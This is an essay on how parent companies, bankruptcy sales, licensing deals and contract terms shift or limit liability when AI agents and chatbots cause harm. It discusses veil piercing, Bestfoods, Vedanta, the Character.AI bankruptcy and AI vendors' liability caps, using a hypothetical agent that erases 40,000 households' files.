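Studies disagree about whether veil-piercing claims succeed more often in tort or contract cases. Thompson found that contract claims did better, and Boyd and Hoffman's *Disputing Limited Liability* (2010) also found piercing more likely where the two sides had chosen to deal with each other. Oh's *Veil-Piercing* (2010) found that tort claims succeeded more often. One would expect that result, because lenders and suppliers, unlike tort victims, could have checked the company's finances or asked its owners for a guarantee.

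Part of the disagreement may come from how the researchers sorted the cases. Oh examined fraud separately, which earlier studies had not done, and found that claims involving fraud or misrepresentation succeeded most often. A supplier the owner lied to can count as a contract claimant in one study and a fraud victim in another. If many winning contract claims are of this kind, moving them into a separate category lowers the success rate of the contract claims that remain.

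Researchers also see only some of the disputes. Strong claims may settle before a judge rules. *Bankruptcy Veil-Piercing* (2011) also suggests that tort victims may be using easier legal theories instead of piercing, such as a claim that the owner was personally careless. The remaining tort piercing cases would then be the weaker ones, and a low success rate would reveal little about a victim's overall chance of being paid.

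Other findings are discouraging for anyone suing a large parent company. Oh found that veil piercing is a greater risk for individual shareholders than for corporate groups. Boyd and Hoffman concluded that very little protects a defendant "apart from being very big".

*Do Courts Get it Right When Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Gevurtz, 2025) examines more than 300 recent decisions in which the claimant won. In about three quarters of them, the court could reasonably have found that the owner had deceived creditors or improperly taken assets out of the company (siphoning). These results suggest which facts the households should look for, but because the sample leaves out failed claims, it does not show how often claimants with evidence of siphoning lose.

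The households would struggle to prove deception, because most of them had never heard of the subsidiary and did not rely on its finances. They have a stronger argument that the parent siphoned money from the subsidiary. If unrelated companies would have agreed a licence fee of $1 million a year, the parent's fee of $2.6 million takes an extra $1.6 million annually. Over ten years, the subsidiary could have kept that $16 million or spent it on insurance. If $2.6 million was a fair price, and the two companies kept separate accounts and proper records, the households would probably lose this part of the case.

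### When the parent is liable for its own conduct

A claimant who can show that the parent itself did something wrong does not need to pierce the veil. The leading American decision, the Supreme Court's *U.S. v. Bestfoods* (1998), concerned pollution from a chemical plant. The plant's former owner, Ott Chemical, was defunct, and the government wanted its parent, CPC International, to pay for the clean-up under a federal statute that covers anyone who "owned or operated" a polluting site.

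The trial court held CPC liable because CPC had chosen Ott's board and filled senior posts with its own people, and because a CPC official had helped to shape Ott's environmental policy. The Supreme Court said that this analysis focused on CPC's relationship with Ott instead of its relationship with the plant. A parent normally chooses its subsidiary's directors, and people who work for both companies can act for each at different times. The trial court should have asked whether CPC operated the plant, meaning that it managed or directed work connected with the pollution, such as waste disposal or compliance with environmental rules.

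*US v Bestfoods Postscript* (Cannon and Michaels, 2003) describes when the Supreme Court thought a parent company could be an operator of its subsidiary's plant. The parent might run the plant in place of the subsidiary or jointly with it. Someone with posts at both companies might depart so far from normal practice that they were serving the parent while supposedly acting for the subsidiary. Or an employee of the parent, with no post at the subsidiary, might direct work at the plant. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts because there was evidence that an employee of the parent, CPC, who had no post at its subsidiary, Ott, had dealt with toxic risks at Ott's plant.

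*Bestfoods* also made it possible to measure what happens when parent companies gain legal protection. Four federal appeals courts had been treating a parent as an operator if it took part in managing the subsidiary's general business (Reed Smith 1998), but the Supreme Court rejected that test. Parents in those courts' regions were suddenly safer from clean-up claims, while much less changed in regions where courts already used a stricter test.

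Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared the subsidiaries of these two groups of parents before and after the decision. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changed pollution equally in both groups, such as a national recession. Toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection, relative to the others. The subsidiaries whose parents had gained protection had also invested less in reducing pollution. In *Discussion*, a set of comments on the study, Sussman (2019) reports that one kind of pollution reduction, changes to the production process, fell by 15% to 17%. Akey and Appel found no evidence that these subsidiaries had produced more or that their parents had moved production between plants.

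Less solvent subsidiaries accounted for most of the increase, as Shavell's model of judgment-proof companies predicts. Another possible explanation is that some subsidiaries' plants became dirtier for lack of expert help, because *Bestfoods* gave parents a reason to keep their own environmental staff away. But that would not obviously affect the less solvent subsidiaries most, so the financial explanation seems better.

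The comparison still assumes that pollution in the two groups would have followed the same trend without the decision, which nobody can test directly. The effect is also moderate, perhaps because the plants still had to satisfy environmental regulators. A subsidiary running an AI agent may face much less regulation of that kind, in which case the parent's protection could matter more.

### Vedanta and Shell

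English courts can hold a parent company liable under the ordinary law of negligence. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (UK Supreme Court, 2019), 1,826 Zambians alleged that a copper mine had been discharging toxic waste for 15 years into the water they used for drinking, livestock and crops. According to *Corporate Liability for Toxic Torts Abroad* (Bradshaw, 2020), they sued in England because the subsidiary that owned the mine might have been unable to pay, whereas the group headed by its British parent, Vedanta, had plenty of money. Vedanta employed only 19 people, but the group employed 82,000.

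The court said there was "nothing special or conclusive" about being a parent. Vedanta would owe the villagers a duty of care if it had intervened sufficiently in the activities that harmed them, just as an outsider might. At that early stage, much of the evidence came from Vedanta's own publications. One report described how its board oversaw the subsidiaries, and the court read it as showing that Vedanta had set environmental standards and implemented them through training, monitoring and enforcement. The court added that a parent might owe a duty if it told the public that it supervised its subsidiaries in this way, even if it did not.

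Two years later, in *Okpabi v Shell*, the same court considered a claim by some 42,500 Nigerians over oil leaks from pipelines that a Shell subsidiary operated. The Court of Appeal had rejected the claim against the parent, partly for lack of evidence that Shell's head office controlled the subsidiary. The Supreme Court said a judge should ask how far the parent had taken over the management of the relevant activity or shared it with the subsidiary, which is not quite the same as asking whether it had control. It also said the lower court was wrong to weigh up the evidence before Shell had disclosed most of its internal documents (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2021).

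Leigh Day, solicitors for claimants in such cases, list four ways a parent company can come to owe a duty. The parent can manage the activity alone or jointly, issue defective advice or group-wide policies, take steps to implement such policies, or claim to supervise the subsidiary. Pounds, in *The Supreme Court revisits corporate responsibility for environmental damage*, points out that the court regarded these only as convenient headings and warned against forcing every case into one of them.

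Both decisions were about whether the claims were strong enough to go to trial in England, and neither found a parent liable. Getting past this stage still matters a great deal to claimants, because it gives them access to the parent's documents and the parent a reason to settle. Vedanta and its subsidiary later agreed a settlement with more than 2,500 villagers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another v Lungowe and others*.

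### Is the parent operating the agent?

In the running example, the parent trained the agent, sends out its updates and can switch it off. A mining group's head office can argue that people in another country ran the mine. An AI developer may find a similar argument harder to make, because many agents still depend on the company that made them. For example, if the parent hosts the model, every deletion on a household's computer starts with a computation on the parent's servers.

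If the parent trained the agent carelessly, the households may have a negligence or product claim against it as the developer, whatever its relationship with the subsidiary. But if the agent was sound when the parent released it, and the harm came from how someone ran it, such as letting it delete files without asking, the households would need to show that the parent took part in running it.

The power to switch off the agent probably isn't enough to show that a parent company manages it. Any parent can close its subsidiary down, and *Bestfoods* treats that kind of power as a normal part of ownership. The parent's use of the power is better evidence. If its engineers regularly pause the agent and decide when it can restart, they share in its management. A failure to act could also count under English law, since Bradshaw reads *Vedanta* as covering omissions. Suppose the erasures spread over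 a morning and an alarm reached the parent's engineers after the first 1,000 households had lost their files. Switching off the agent then would have saved the other 39,000 households $19.5 million.

*Bestfoods* interpreted a pollution statute, so an American court hearing a negligence claim over an AI agent would not have to follow it. Its distinction between supervising a company and running a facility would still be a natural starting point, and the English cases ask something similar. On either approach, facts like these would matter:

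| Evidence | Consistent with ordinary oversight | Suggests the parent ran the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Updates | The parent offers new versions, and the subsidiary decides whether to install them | The parent installs updates without asking the subsidiary |
| Permission to delete | The parent publishes general guidance | The parent's staff set the limits on what the agent can delete |
| Monitoring | The parent receives a monthly summary | The parent's engineers receive live alerts and decide what to do |
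| Staff | Some directors sit on both boards | Parent employees with no post at the subsidiary run the service |
| Public statements | The parent names the subsidiary as responsible for safety | The parent says it supervises every copy of the agent |

Terminal had to pay because it serviced and dispatched cabs that other companies owned. A parent that maintains an agent and assigns its tasks is doing something similar. However, Terminal's name was on the cabs, whereas the households may know only the reseller's brand.

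Most of the proof would be in release logs, access records, incident reports and messages between engineers, all of which belong to the companies. It therefore matters whether a court tests the claim before or after the claimants see these documents. After *Okpabi*, an English court should normally assume that the claimants' factual allegations are true until the claimants have seen the documents. In New York, Walkovszky's first complaint against Carlton failed because it alleged too few specific facts.

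Kanojia's *Fiduciary Black Boxes* proposes shifting the burden of proof. If an AI agent did something that would have been a breach of duty by a human officer, a court would presume that the company's directors had been negligent unless they showed that they had proper controls and procedures for dealing with problems. This would ease the problem of evidence, but it suits the households poorly because officers generally owe these duties to their company and its investors, and the directors in question might be those of the subsidiary. The paper also suggests letting companies cap their financial exposure from AI agents in advance, which could leave victims to bear any losses above the cap.

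A parent can also plan around these rules. Bradshaw fears that after *Vedanta* parents will supervise their subsidiaries less and publish less about that supervision. For an AI agent, that could mean turning off the live alerts that would have stopped the erasures after 1,000 households. The parent might instead move its engineers into a second subsidiary with few assets, keep the software and the cash, and only collect fees. The households would then have to prove that people acting for the parent still made the important decisions. That would often be true, because a parent that actually left those decisions to others would lose much of its control over its product.

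## Bankruptcy, asset sales and licensing deals

A company that owes damages can sell its business and keep the debt. A buyer of the company's shares gets the whole company, including its debts, but a buyer of only its assets, such as its software, brand and contracts, normally takes on only the debts listed in the purchase contract. Bondoro's *Francesca’s Acquisition* summarises a typical contract, from the sale of a clothing chain, that leaves the seller "solely and exclusively liable" for everything the buyer did not agree to take on.

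If the buyer pays a fair price, claimants are no worse off, because they can collect from the cash instead of the business. They lose when the price is too low, or when the owners take the money before anyone has won a judgment.

Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play characters, is the best-documented AI case. Its chatbots mostly produce text, so they are not agents in the sense used here, but the same rules determine what happens to the claims.

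### The deal with Google

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character Technologies, the company behind the app. In August 2024 Google took a non-exclusive licence to the company's language-model technology and hired both founders, along with about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees. Google did not buy the company, which kept the app and its users. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) gives the licence fee as $2.7 billion, the figure The Wall Street Journal reported in 2024. According to press reports at the time, the deal also bought out the company's outside investors at a valuation of about $2.5 billion, up from $1 billion the year before.

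Microsoft had made a similar deal with the AI company Inflection a few months earlier, and Amazon had made one with Adept, another AI company. Licensing the technology and hiring the staff can be quicker than a merger and may avoid a review by competition authorities. The UK's competition regulator still decided that Microsoft's deal with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it. Tort claimants have a harder time arguing that such a deal is a merger, because the original company still exists and they can still sue it.

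Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot and died by suicide that February. The Google deal took place between his death and the lawsuit, but that timing does not show that anyone designed the deal to leave such claims with Character.AI.

Google argued that it was a separate company and had not designed or run the app. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the case to proceed, including two claims against Google. The first treated Google as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the founders had first built the underlying model at Google, and that Google had helped to integrate it into the app. The second was for aiding and abetting, because Garcia alleged that Google knew of the dangers and supplied computing services anyway. Like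 the claim against the parent in *Bestfoods*, both depended on the defendant's own conduct, so Garcia did not have to show that Google had bought the company.

No court decided whether the allegations were true. Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* reports that in January 2026 Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle lawsuits over injuries to underage users, including two suicides. *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) adds that the terms were confidential, that neither company admitted liability, and that other families kept suing. MLex's *Character Tech, Google settle Colorado suits over AI chatbots, parties tell court* (2026) reports that both companies had also signed settlements with minors in Colorado by the end of July, though a court still had to approve them. Outsiders cannot tell how much Google contributed.

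### The bankruptcy and the auction

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware (case 26-11603). Under Chapter 11, a company keeps operating while a court supervises the sale of its assets and the payment of its debts. In its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company proposed to sell substantially all of its assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances".

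Besides facing lawsuits, Character.AI was losing money. According to the chief executive's declaration, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), computing cost $10 million a month in 2025, while revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month. By August 2026 the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

The legal claims made the company hard to sell. *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers* (Rijo, 2026) describes a declaration by the company's banker. According to the declaration, an earlier bank had approached about 28 possible buyers and received one proposal, which came to nothing. The usual explanation was that the "litigation and regulatory overhang" was too great. The main argument for letting a court separate the claims from the business is that a buyer who does not fear old lawsuits will pay more, and the extra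 money goes to the creditors, including the injured people.

Bidding for the platform opened at $10 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names the winner as Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which bid over $32 million in cash and other consideration for the app, brand and AI models. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney won a perpetual, non-exclusive licence for $20 million, along with "certain Company claims" that Character.ai's announcement does not identify. Disney had already hired most of the staff, so this was the company's second licence-and-hire deal in just over two years. Both sales still needed the court's approval, and the judge had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

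Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs*, found from Delaware's records that Smirks and Pangs was one day old when the bankrupt chatbot company chose it as opening bidder. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the chatbot company tried to keep the buyer's backer secret until the judge required it to name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Buyers often set up a new company for a purchase, which gives the investors behind it limited liability.

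State attorneys general objected to the sale mainly on grounds of privacy and child safety. In October, 40 of them asked the court to attach nine conditions to any sale to protect users. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's draft contract included none of them. In November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the auction. They estimated that it covered the chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). The company now says that no under-18 accounts or data will go to the buyer. This is a real concession on privacy, but it sets aside no money for injured users.

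| Party | What it received | Position on harms before the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Google | A licence, the founders and about 30 other staff | Settled the first group of suits; other families can sue it for its own conduct |
| Outside investors | A buyout in 2024, at a reported valuation of $2.5 billion | Limited liability protects them, unless creditors can recover the payments |
| The founders | Jobs at Google and, by press accounts, large payments | Garcia and the state of Kentucky both named them as defendants |
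| Disney | A licence, most of the remaining staff and certain claims | Seeks an order giving it the assets free of claims |
| Smirks and Pangs | The app, the brand and the AI models | Its contract requires a court finding that it is not liable |
| Character Technologies | The money from both sales | Still owes whatever claimants can prove |

Injured users who have not been paid must now claim against the money in the last row. Disney paid $7.5 million of its price before the bankruptcy, so the two sales should bring in about $37.2 million in new cash. The company estimated its liabilities at $50 million to $100 million. At August's rate of loss, it would use up another $21 million to $24 million by the time the sales closed at the end of December, although losing most of its staff has probably lowered that rate. Any secured lenders and the lawyers and bankers working on the case are paid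 first. Injured users then share what is left with the other unsecured creditors, unless the company has insurance that covers their claims.

Bankruptcy automatically halts lawsuits against the bankrupt company, but usually not those against its co-defendants. New claimants can therefore still sue Google and the founders. The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* names the company and its founders but not Google, so any money the state collects outside the bankruptcy would have to come from the founders.

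### When the buyer has to pay

Outside bankruptcy, American courts hold the buyer of a business liable for the seller's earlier harms in four situations, under rules called successor liability. The first is that the buyer agreed, expressly or by implication, to take on the liability. The second is that the sale was in effect a merger, which usually means that the seller closed down and its owners received shares in the buyer. The third is that the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, with the same owners and managers under a new name. The fourth is that the parties arranged the sale to escape the seller's debts.

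A few states, including California, go further for defective products. A buyer that keeps making the same product line can be liable for units its predecessor sold, if the takeover left victims with no real remedy against the predecessor and the buyer benefits from the predecessor's reputation. This rule could fit AI agents fairly well, since the buyer would often be running the same software.

None of this easily fits Google's deal, because Character Technologies kept operating for 26 months afterward and its investors reportedly received cash instead of Google shares. The buyer of the app is a more natural target because it will run the same service for the same users, but the bankruptcy court can protect it.

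Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code allows a sale free of another person's interest in the property if any one of five conditions holds, such as the person's consent or a genuine dispute about the interest. The most important condition for injured people is that a court could make them accept money in place of the interest. In 2003, a federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy court applied this condition and held that employees with discrimination claims against the airline TWA could not pursue the airline that bought its assets. The court was concerned that those employees would otherwise be paid ahead of creditors with equal or better rights. Chapter11Cases' *Bankruptcy Court Rejects Union Challenge to $28 Million Gaming Asset Sale* describes a Texas judge's January 2026 decision that bankruptcy courts can approve sales free of successor liability.

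Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the buyer's contract requires the court to find the buyer not liable for "any user interactions" before closing. Such an order would not cover what the buyer does after closing. If it keeps running a chatbot it knows is dangerous, later victims could sue it for its own negligence.

A sale order may also fail to bind people who never had a proper chance to object. In its 2009 bankruptcy, General Motors sold its business to a new company free of most old claims. Five years later, the new company recalled millions of cars with faulty ignition switches. A federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the old company had known, or should have known, about the defect and could have written to the owners. Because it had not written to them, the sale order could not block their claims against the new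 company.

Character Technologies said its roughly 163 million current and past users were not creditors to whom it owed notice. *Character.ai says its 163 million users are not bankruptcy creditors* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company planned to inform them through its blog and app, since even emailing them all would cost too much. This is reasonable for most users, who have nothing to claim. But the attorneys general say the company's data includes risk scores for users it had flagged. If those scores identify people the chatbots may have harmed, those people have a much better argument that the company should have contacted them directly.

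### Recovering what has already left

Fraudulent-transfer law lets creditors recover assets that a company gave away before it failed, sometimes without having to prove fraud.

In one type of fraudulent transfer, the company must have intended to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. Few people admit to this, so courts look for warning signs, typically a transfer to an insider, a pending or threatened lawsuit, and the removal of nearly everything the company owned.

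The other version does not depend on motive. Creditors must show that the company received less than reasonably equivalent value, and that it was insolvent, was left with too little capital for its business, or was taking on debts it could not pay. A buyer who acted in good faith and paid a fair price can normally keep the asset.

These tests could apply to Character.AI's 2024 deal. The Bankruptcy Code's rule covers only the two years before the filing, a period that began on October 12, 2024, about ten weeks after the deal. But most states allow four years, and a bankrupt company's estate can also use state law.

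A challenge to the licence itself looks weak, because Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence from a company that investors had valued at $1 billion the year before. Creditors would have a better case against the payments to shareholders, since a company that buys back its own shares generally gets nothing its creditors can use. But they would also have to show that the buyout left the company with too little money, and its survival for another 26 months is evidence against that. US bankruptcy law also protects many payments for shares from this kind of challenge.

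### Moving the claims instead of the assets

Johnson & Johnson tried to separate its talc liabilities from its consumer business. By 2021, some 38,000 people were suing over cancers they blamed on its talc powder, a link the company denied. Texas law allows a company to split in two and divide its assets and debts between the resulting companies, a process called a divisional merger. The group's American consumer business did this in October 2021. One of the resulting companies, LTL Management, received the talc claims, and the other received nearly everything else. LTL filed for bankruptcy two days later.

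Without funding, LTL would have been an obvious target for fraudulent-transfer claims. Johnson & Johnson and the new consumer business therefore promised to fund LTL's talc liabilities up to the value of that business, estimated at $61.5 billion. In January 2023 a federal appeals court dismissed the bankruptcy because of that promise. The court held that only a company in financial distress can properly use Chapter 11, and that LTL could call on far more money than it was likely to need in the near future.

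LTL filed again about two hours after the first case formally ended, with much less funding and a proposed $8.9 billion settlement. A bankruptcy judge dismissed the second case too, finding that LTL was still not in immediate financial distress. Another Johnson & Johnson subsidiary, Red River Talc, then filed for bankruptcy in Texas with the support of many claimants' lawyers. In March 2025 a judge rejected its plan because the claimants' vote was seriously flawed and the plan would have released other companies from claims without the claimants' proper consent.

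These decisions left the group in a difficult position, because a subsidiary with plenty of money was not in financial distress, but creditors could attack the split if the subsidiary had very little. Courts elsewhere have been more tolerant, and an asbestos subsidiary that Georgia-Pacific created by the same method has been in bankruptcy in North Carolina since 2017. Also, the J&J cases decided who may use bankruptcy, and they did not forbid companies to divide themselves.

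The objection to releasing other companies came from the Supreme Court's 2024 decision on Purdue Pharma, which made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Its owners, the Sackler family, had taken about $11 billion out of the company in the decade before its 2019 bankruptcy. They offered to return up to $6 billion if the bankruptcy plan ended all opioid lawsuits against them, including lawsuits by people who had not agreed to the plan. The Sacklers had not filed for bankruptcy themselves or put all their assets before the court.

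In the Purdue Pharma case, the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a Chapter 11 plan cannot release owners like the Sacklers, who had not filed for bankruptcy themselves, without the claimants' consent. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting, warned that victims might end up with nothing, because the settlement depended on the family's money and the family wanted full protection in return. That has not happened so far. In November 2025 a judge approved a new settlement of about $7.4 billion, most of it from the Sacklers, under which only creditors who agree give up their claims against the family. This one settlement does not prove that victims will always do better without forced releases, especially where the owners are less rich or easier to sue.

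Under the decision, a Character.AI bankruptcy plan could not force injured users to give up claims against Google or the founders. The decision did not change the rules that protect buyers under Section 363.

### The subsidiary dissolves

Suppose that a month after the agent erases the households' files, the subsidiary transfers its $1 million to the parent and dissolves. The parent then licenses the agent to a new subsidiary, which hires the same staff and supplies the same reseller.

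The parent gains little just by dissolving the subsidiary. If the subsidiary is a Delaware corporation, the households can sue it for three years after it dissolves. They can also recover from the parent the $1 million it received when the subsidiary closed, which is $25 per household.

The new subsidiary looks like a mere continuation of the old one, since it has the same owner, staff, software and customer. A court could well hold it liable for the full $20 million. But if the parent has given it only $1 million too, holding it liable adds another $25 per household, and the parent can license the agent to a third company.

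Fraudulent-transfer law is more useful to the households because it lets them recover from whoever received the money. How much they could recover depends heavily on what a fair licence fee would have been. If $2.6 million a year was fair, the old subsidiary's break-even business was worth almost nothing, and the parent took nothing by moving it. If a fair fee was $1 million, a court might value the business at five years of the $1.6 million difference, or $8 million, provided the licence had long enough to run and the customers were likely to stay. It might also order the parent to return four years of excess fees, another $6.4 million. Together with the original $1 million, the households would have $15.4 million, or $385 each.

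The parent would contest nearly all of this, arguing that it had merely ended a licence and that the subsidiary had transferred nothing. A federal appeals court rejected a similar argument in 2016, holding that an oil-change chain made a transfer when it gave up leases shortly before bankruptcy, but the outcome here would depend on whether the parent already had the right to cancel. To challenge the past fees, the households would also have to show that the payments left the subsidiary with too little capital for its business, which is as hard to judge as in a veil-piercing case. The timing would help them show intent, since the subsidiary moved everything it had to an insider when thousands of claims were on the way.

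A more careful parent might put the subsidiary into bankruptcy and have the new company buy the business under Section 363. If the court approved the sale and the households received proper notice, the sale order could block their successor claims against the new company. But the court would examine the price closely because the parent would be on both sides of the deal. Bankruptcy would also let creditors investigate ten years of licence fees, and a parent that had overcharged its subsidiary would have good reason to avoid that investigation.

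## Resellers and contracts that pass liability down the supply chain

A company can also limit its liability through its contracts, without moving any assets. Nineteenth-century manufacturers hardly needed to do this because, under a rule called privity, people injured by a product could usually sue only the company that had sold it to them. A manufacturer that sold through dealers therefore rarely had to pay.

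### How the whole chain became liable

Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer and was injured when the wooden spokes of a wheel crumbled. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but a reasonable inspection would have revealed the weakness. Buick argued that it owed a duty of care only to the dealer. In *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. New York's highest court held that if a product is dangerous when badly made, its maker owes a duty of care to anyone the maker can expect to use it.

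MacPherson still had to prove carelessness. California's Supreme Court removed that requirement in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), after a piece of wood flew out of a power tool and hit William Greenman on the head. His wife had given him the tool, and its maker argued that he had complained too late under sales law. The court held that the delay did not matter because a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort when its defective product injures someone. It wanted the companies that market such products to bear the cost of injuries, since the injured people cannot protect themselves.

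A year later, in *Vandermark v. Ford*, the same court extended strict liability to sellers. Chester Vandermark's new car had gone off the road because of faulty brakes. Ford argued that its dealer had made the final inspection and adjustments, and the dealer relied on a sales contract that limited its obligations to replacing parts. The court rejected both defences. Justice Roger Traynor reasoned that the dealer might be the only company an injured person could sue, and that it could press the manufacturer to make safer cars. The two companies could then divide the cost as part of their ongoing business. The limit in the sales contract applied only to claims under that contract, so Vandermark could still sue the dealer in tort.

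Most American states adopted similar rules. But these cases were about bodily injury, and in 1965 the California court held that strict liability does not cover purely financial losses, which it left to the terms of sale. Many harms AI agents cause are purely or almost purely financial. Contract terms that would not protect a carmaker from an injury claim may therefore still protect an AI company.

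### Component makers and innocent sellers

Courts were more reluctant to hold companies liable when they supplied only a part of a product. A component supplier is liable if the part itself is defective. If the part is sound but the finished product is not, the supplier is liable only if it played a substantial role in designing the part into the product. Without this limit, a company that sells screws or plastics would have to study everything its customers make.

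This rule can leave victims with nobody to pay them. In the 1980s, Vitek sold jaw implants that contained a few cents' worth of DuPont's Teflon. The implants broke up inside patients' jaws, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont and mostly lost, because Teflon was safe for many other uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. In 1998, Congress passed a law to protect companies that supply materials for implants.

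A company that supplies only an AI model could make the same argument as DuPont. If an agent builder takes a sound general-purpose model and lets it delete files without asking, the defect is in the builder's design. The argument is weaker if the model deletes files despite an instruction not to, because then the component itself may be defective. It is also weaker if the model supplier's engineers helped design the agent. In the running example the parent made the whole agent, so the rule does not protect it. A parent that only licensed the model to its subsidiary, which then built the rest of the agent, would have a better defence.

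Many state legislatures have also narrowed claims against sellers through "innocent seller" statutes, which generally protect a shop or distributor that did not make the product and did nothing wrong itself. These statutes differ most on what happens when the manufacturer cannot pay. Nebraska bars strict liability claims against a seller that is not the manufacturer, even when the manufacturer is insolvent. In Washington State, a seller is liable as if it were the manufacturer when the courts cannot reach a solvent manufacturer, or when the seller put its own brand on the product.

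If these statutes cover software at all, the reseller in the running example would escape strict liability in Nebraska, even though the subsidiary has only $1 million. In Washington, the reseller would be liable if it sold the agent under its own name. Otherwise, its liability would depend on whether the parent, which can pay, also counted as a manufacturer.

### The terms that AI companies publish

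Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that build products on its models, and took effect in June 2025 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. Large customers of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, accept its *Enterprise Terms of Service* (2026). The May 2025 edition of OpenAI's agreement with business customers also covers sales through resellers. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* summarizes a newer edition, which it dates to January 2026, and reports the same twelve-month cap and compulsory arbitration.

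| Term | Anthropic (model developer) | Cognition (agent builder) | OpenAI (direct or through a reseller) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most the company will pay | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees | Twelve months' fees, unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully |
| Lost data | Excluded | Excluded, and the customer must keep backups | Indirect losses excluded, with no mention of data |
| Warranty | None on performance: "as is" | None on performance: "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation; otherwise "as is" |
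| Indemnity to the customer | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only | Intellectual property claims only |
| Indemnity from the customer | Claims about the customer's data or prohibited uses | Claims about the customer's data, negligence or unauthorised uses, among others | Claims about the customer's content, its own applications or prohibited uses |
| Disputes | One arbitrator, in San Francisco or Dublin; no class actions | One arbitrator, in New York | One arbitrator, in San Francisco or remotely; no class actions |

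If a contract caps liability at twelve months' payments, a small firm that pays $200 a month for an agent could recover at most $2,400, even if the agent destroyed its business. Cognition's *Platform Terms of Service* (2025) set the cap at six months' payments for customers who sign up on its website, which may limit the same firm to $1,200.

An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses or legal liability. All three companies promise to defend customers against claims that the AI infringed a copyright or patent, with some exceptions, but none indemnifies customers for harm that an agent does to other people. Customers give the companies broader indemnities. A business that builds an agent on OpenAI's models must cover OpenAI against any third-party claim related to that agent. Read literally, this includes claims where the model was at fault, though a court might read it more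 narrowly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, also make users "responsible for actions" that OpenAI's agents take.

A reseller may pass on the developer's terms. Carahsoft, which resells software to American government agencies, posts a copy of OpenAI's agreement, which the buyer accepts along with the order form. The buyer pays the reseller, but the agreement's limits on liability still protect OpenAI. In the May 2025 edition, the cap is the amount the customer paid "to OpenAI" over twelve months. A customer that paid only a reseller might have paid OpenAI nothing, so OpenAI could argue for a cap of zero, though a court would probably count the money the reseller passed on.

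These terms have a reasonable defence. The customer decides which files and accounts an agent can reach, and often knows far better than the developer how much damage a mistake could do. A company that charges $200 a month also cannot insure every customer against ruinous losses. But customers cannot retrain a model or inspect how it makes decisions, and most have no power to negotiate. If the main suppliers all offer similar terms, customers cannot get better protection by switching.

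The New Jersey Supreme Court faced a similar problem in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960). The major American carmakers all used the same warranty, which covered only the replacement of faulty parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. The court refused to let that warranty block a claim by a woman whose car's steering had failed, partly because buyers could not get better terms from another manufacturer. Courts are much more willing to enforce such limits between businesses, especially for financial losses. Even then, California law, which governs Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts with most customers outside Europe, does not let a company limit its liability for deliberate harm.

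### Who pays the $20 million

Suppose each household pays $100 a year, or $4 million in all, for the agent that erased its files. The marketplace keeps $400,000 and the reseller $600,000. As before, the subsidiary receives $3 million and pays its parent a licence fee of $2.6 million. Each contract limits damages to the previous twelve months' fees.

Each household can then recover at most $100 of its $500 from the reseller. The reseller owes the households $4 million and can claim $3 million of that from the subsidiary, which has only $1 million. The subsidiary can claim up to $2.6 million from the parent, but the parent controls the subsidiary and can stop it from suing. If the subsidiary went bankrupt, a trustee acting for its creditors could bring the claim instead, and the parent would lose one year's licence fee.

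The final losses depend on which contract terms are enforceable and whom the households can sue. The table leaves out legal costs and any claim against the marketplace.

| Situation | Households bear | Reseller bears | Subsidiary bears | Parent bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every contract excludes lost data | $20 million | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Every contract only caps damages | $16 million | $3 million | $1 million | $0 |
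| The same, but a trustee claims from the parent | $16 million | $1 million | $0.4 million | $2.6 million |
| The cap does not bind the households, and the reseller can pay | $0 | $19 million | $1 million | $0 |
| The households win a tort claim against the parent | $0 | $0 | $0 | $20 million |

The first row is closest to the contracts that Anthropic and Cognition publish, because both exclude losses of data. The outcome in the fourth row could happen if a court treated the reseller like the dealer in *Vandermark*, or if consumer law struck down the cap. The reseller would then owe the full $20 million, but its contract with the subsidiary would still limit how much it could get back.

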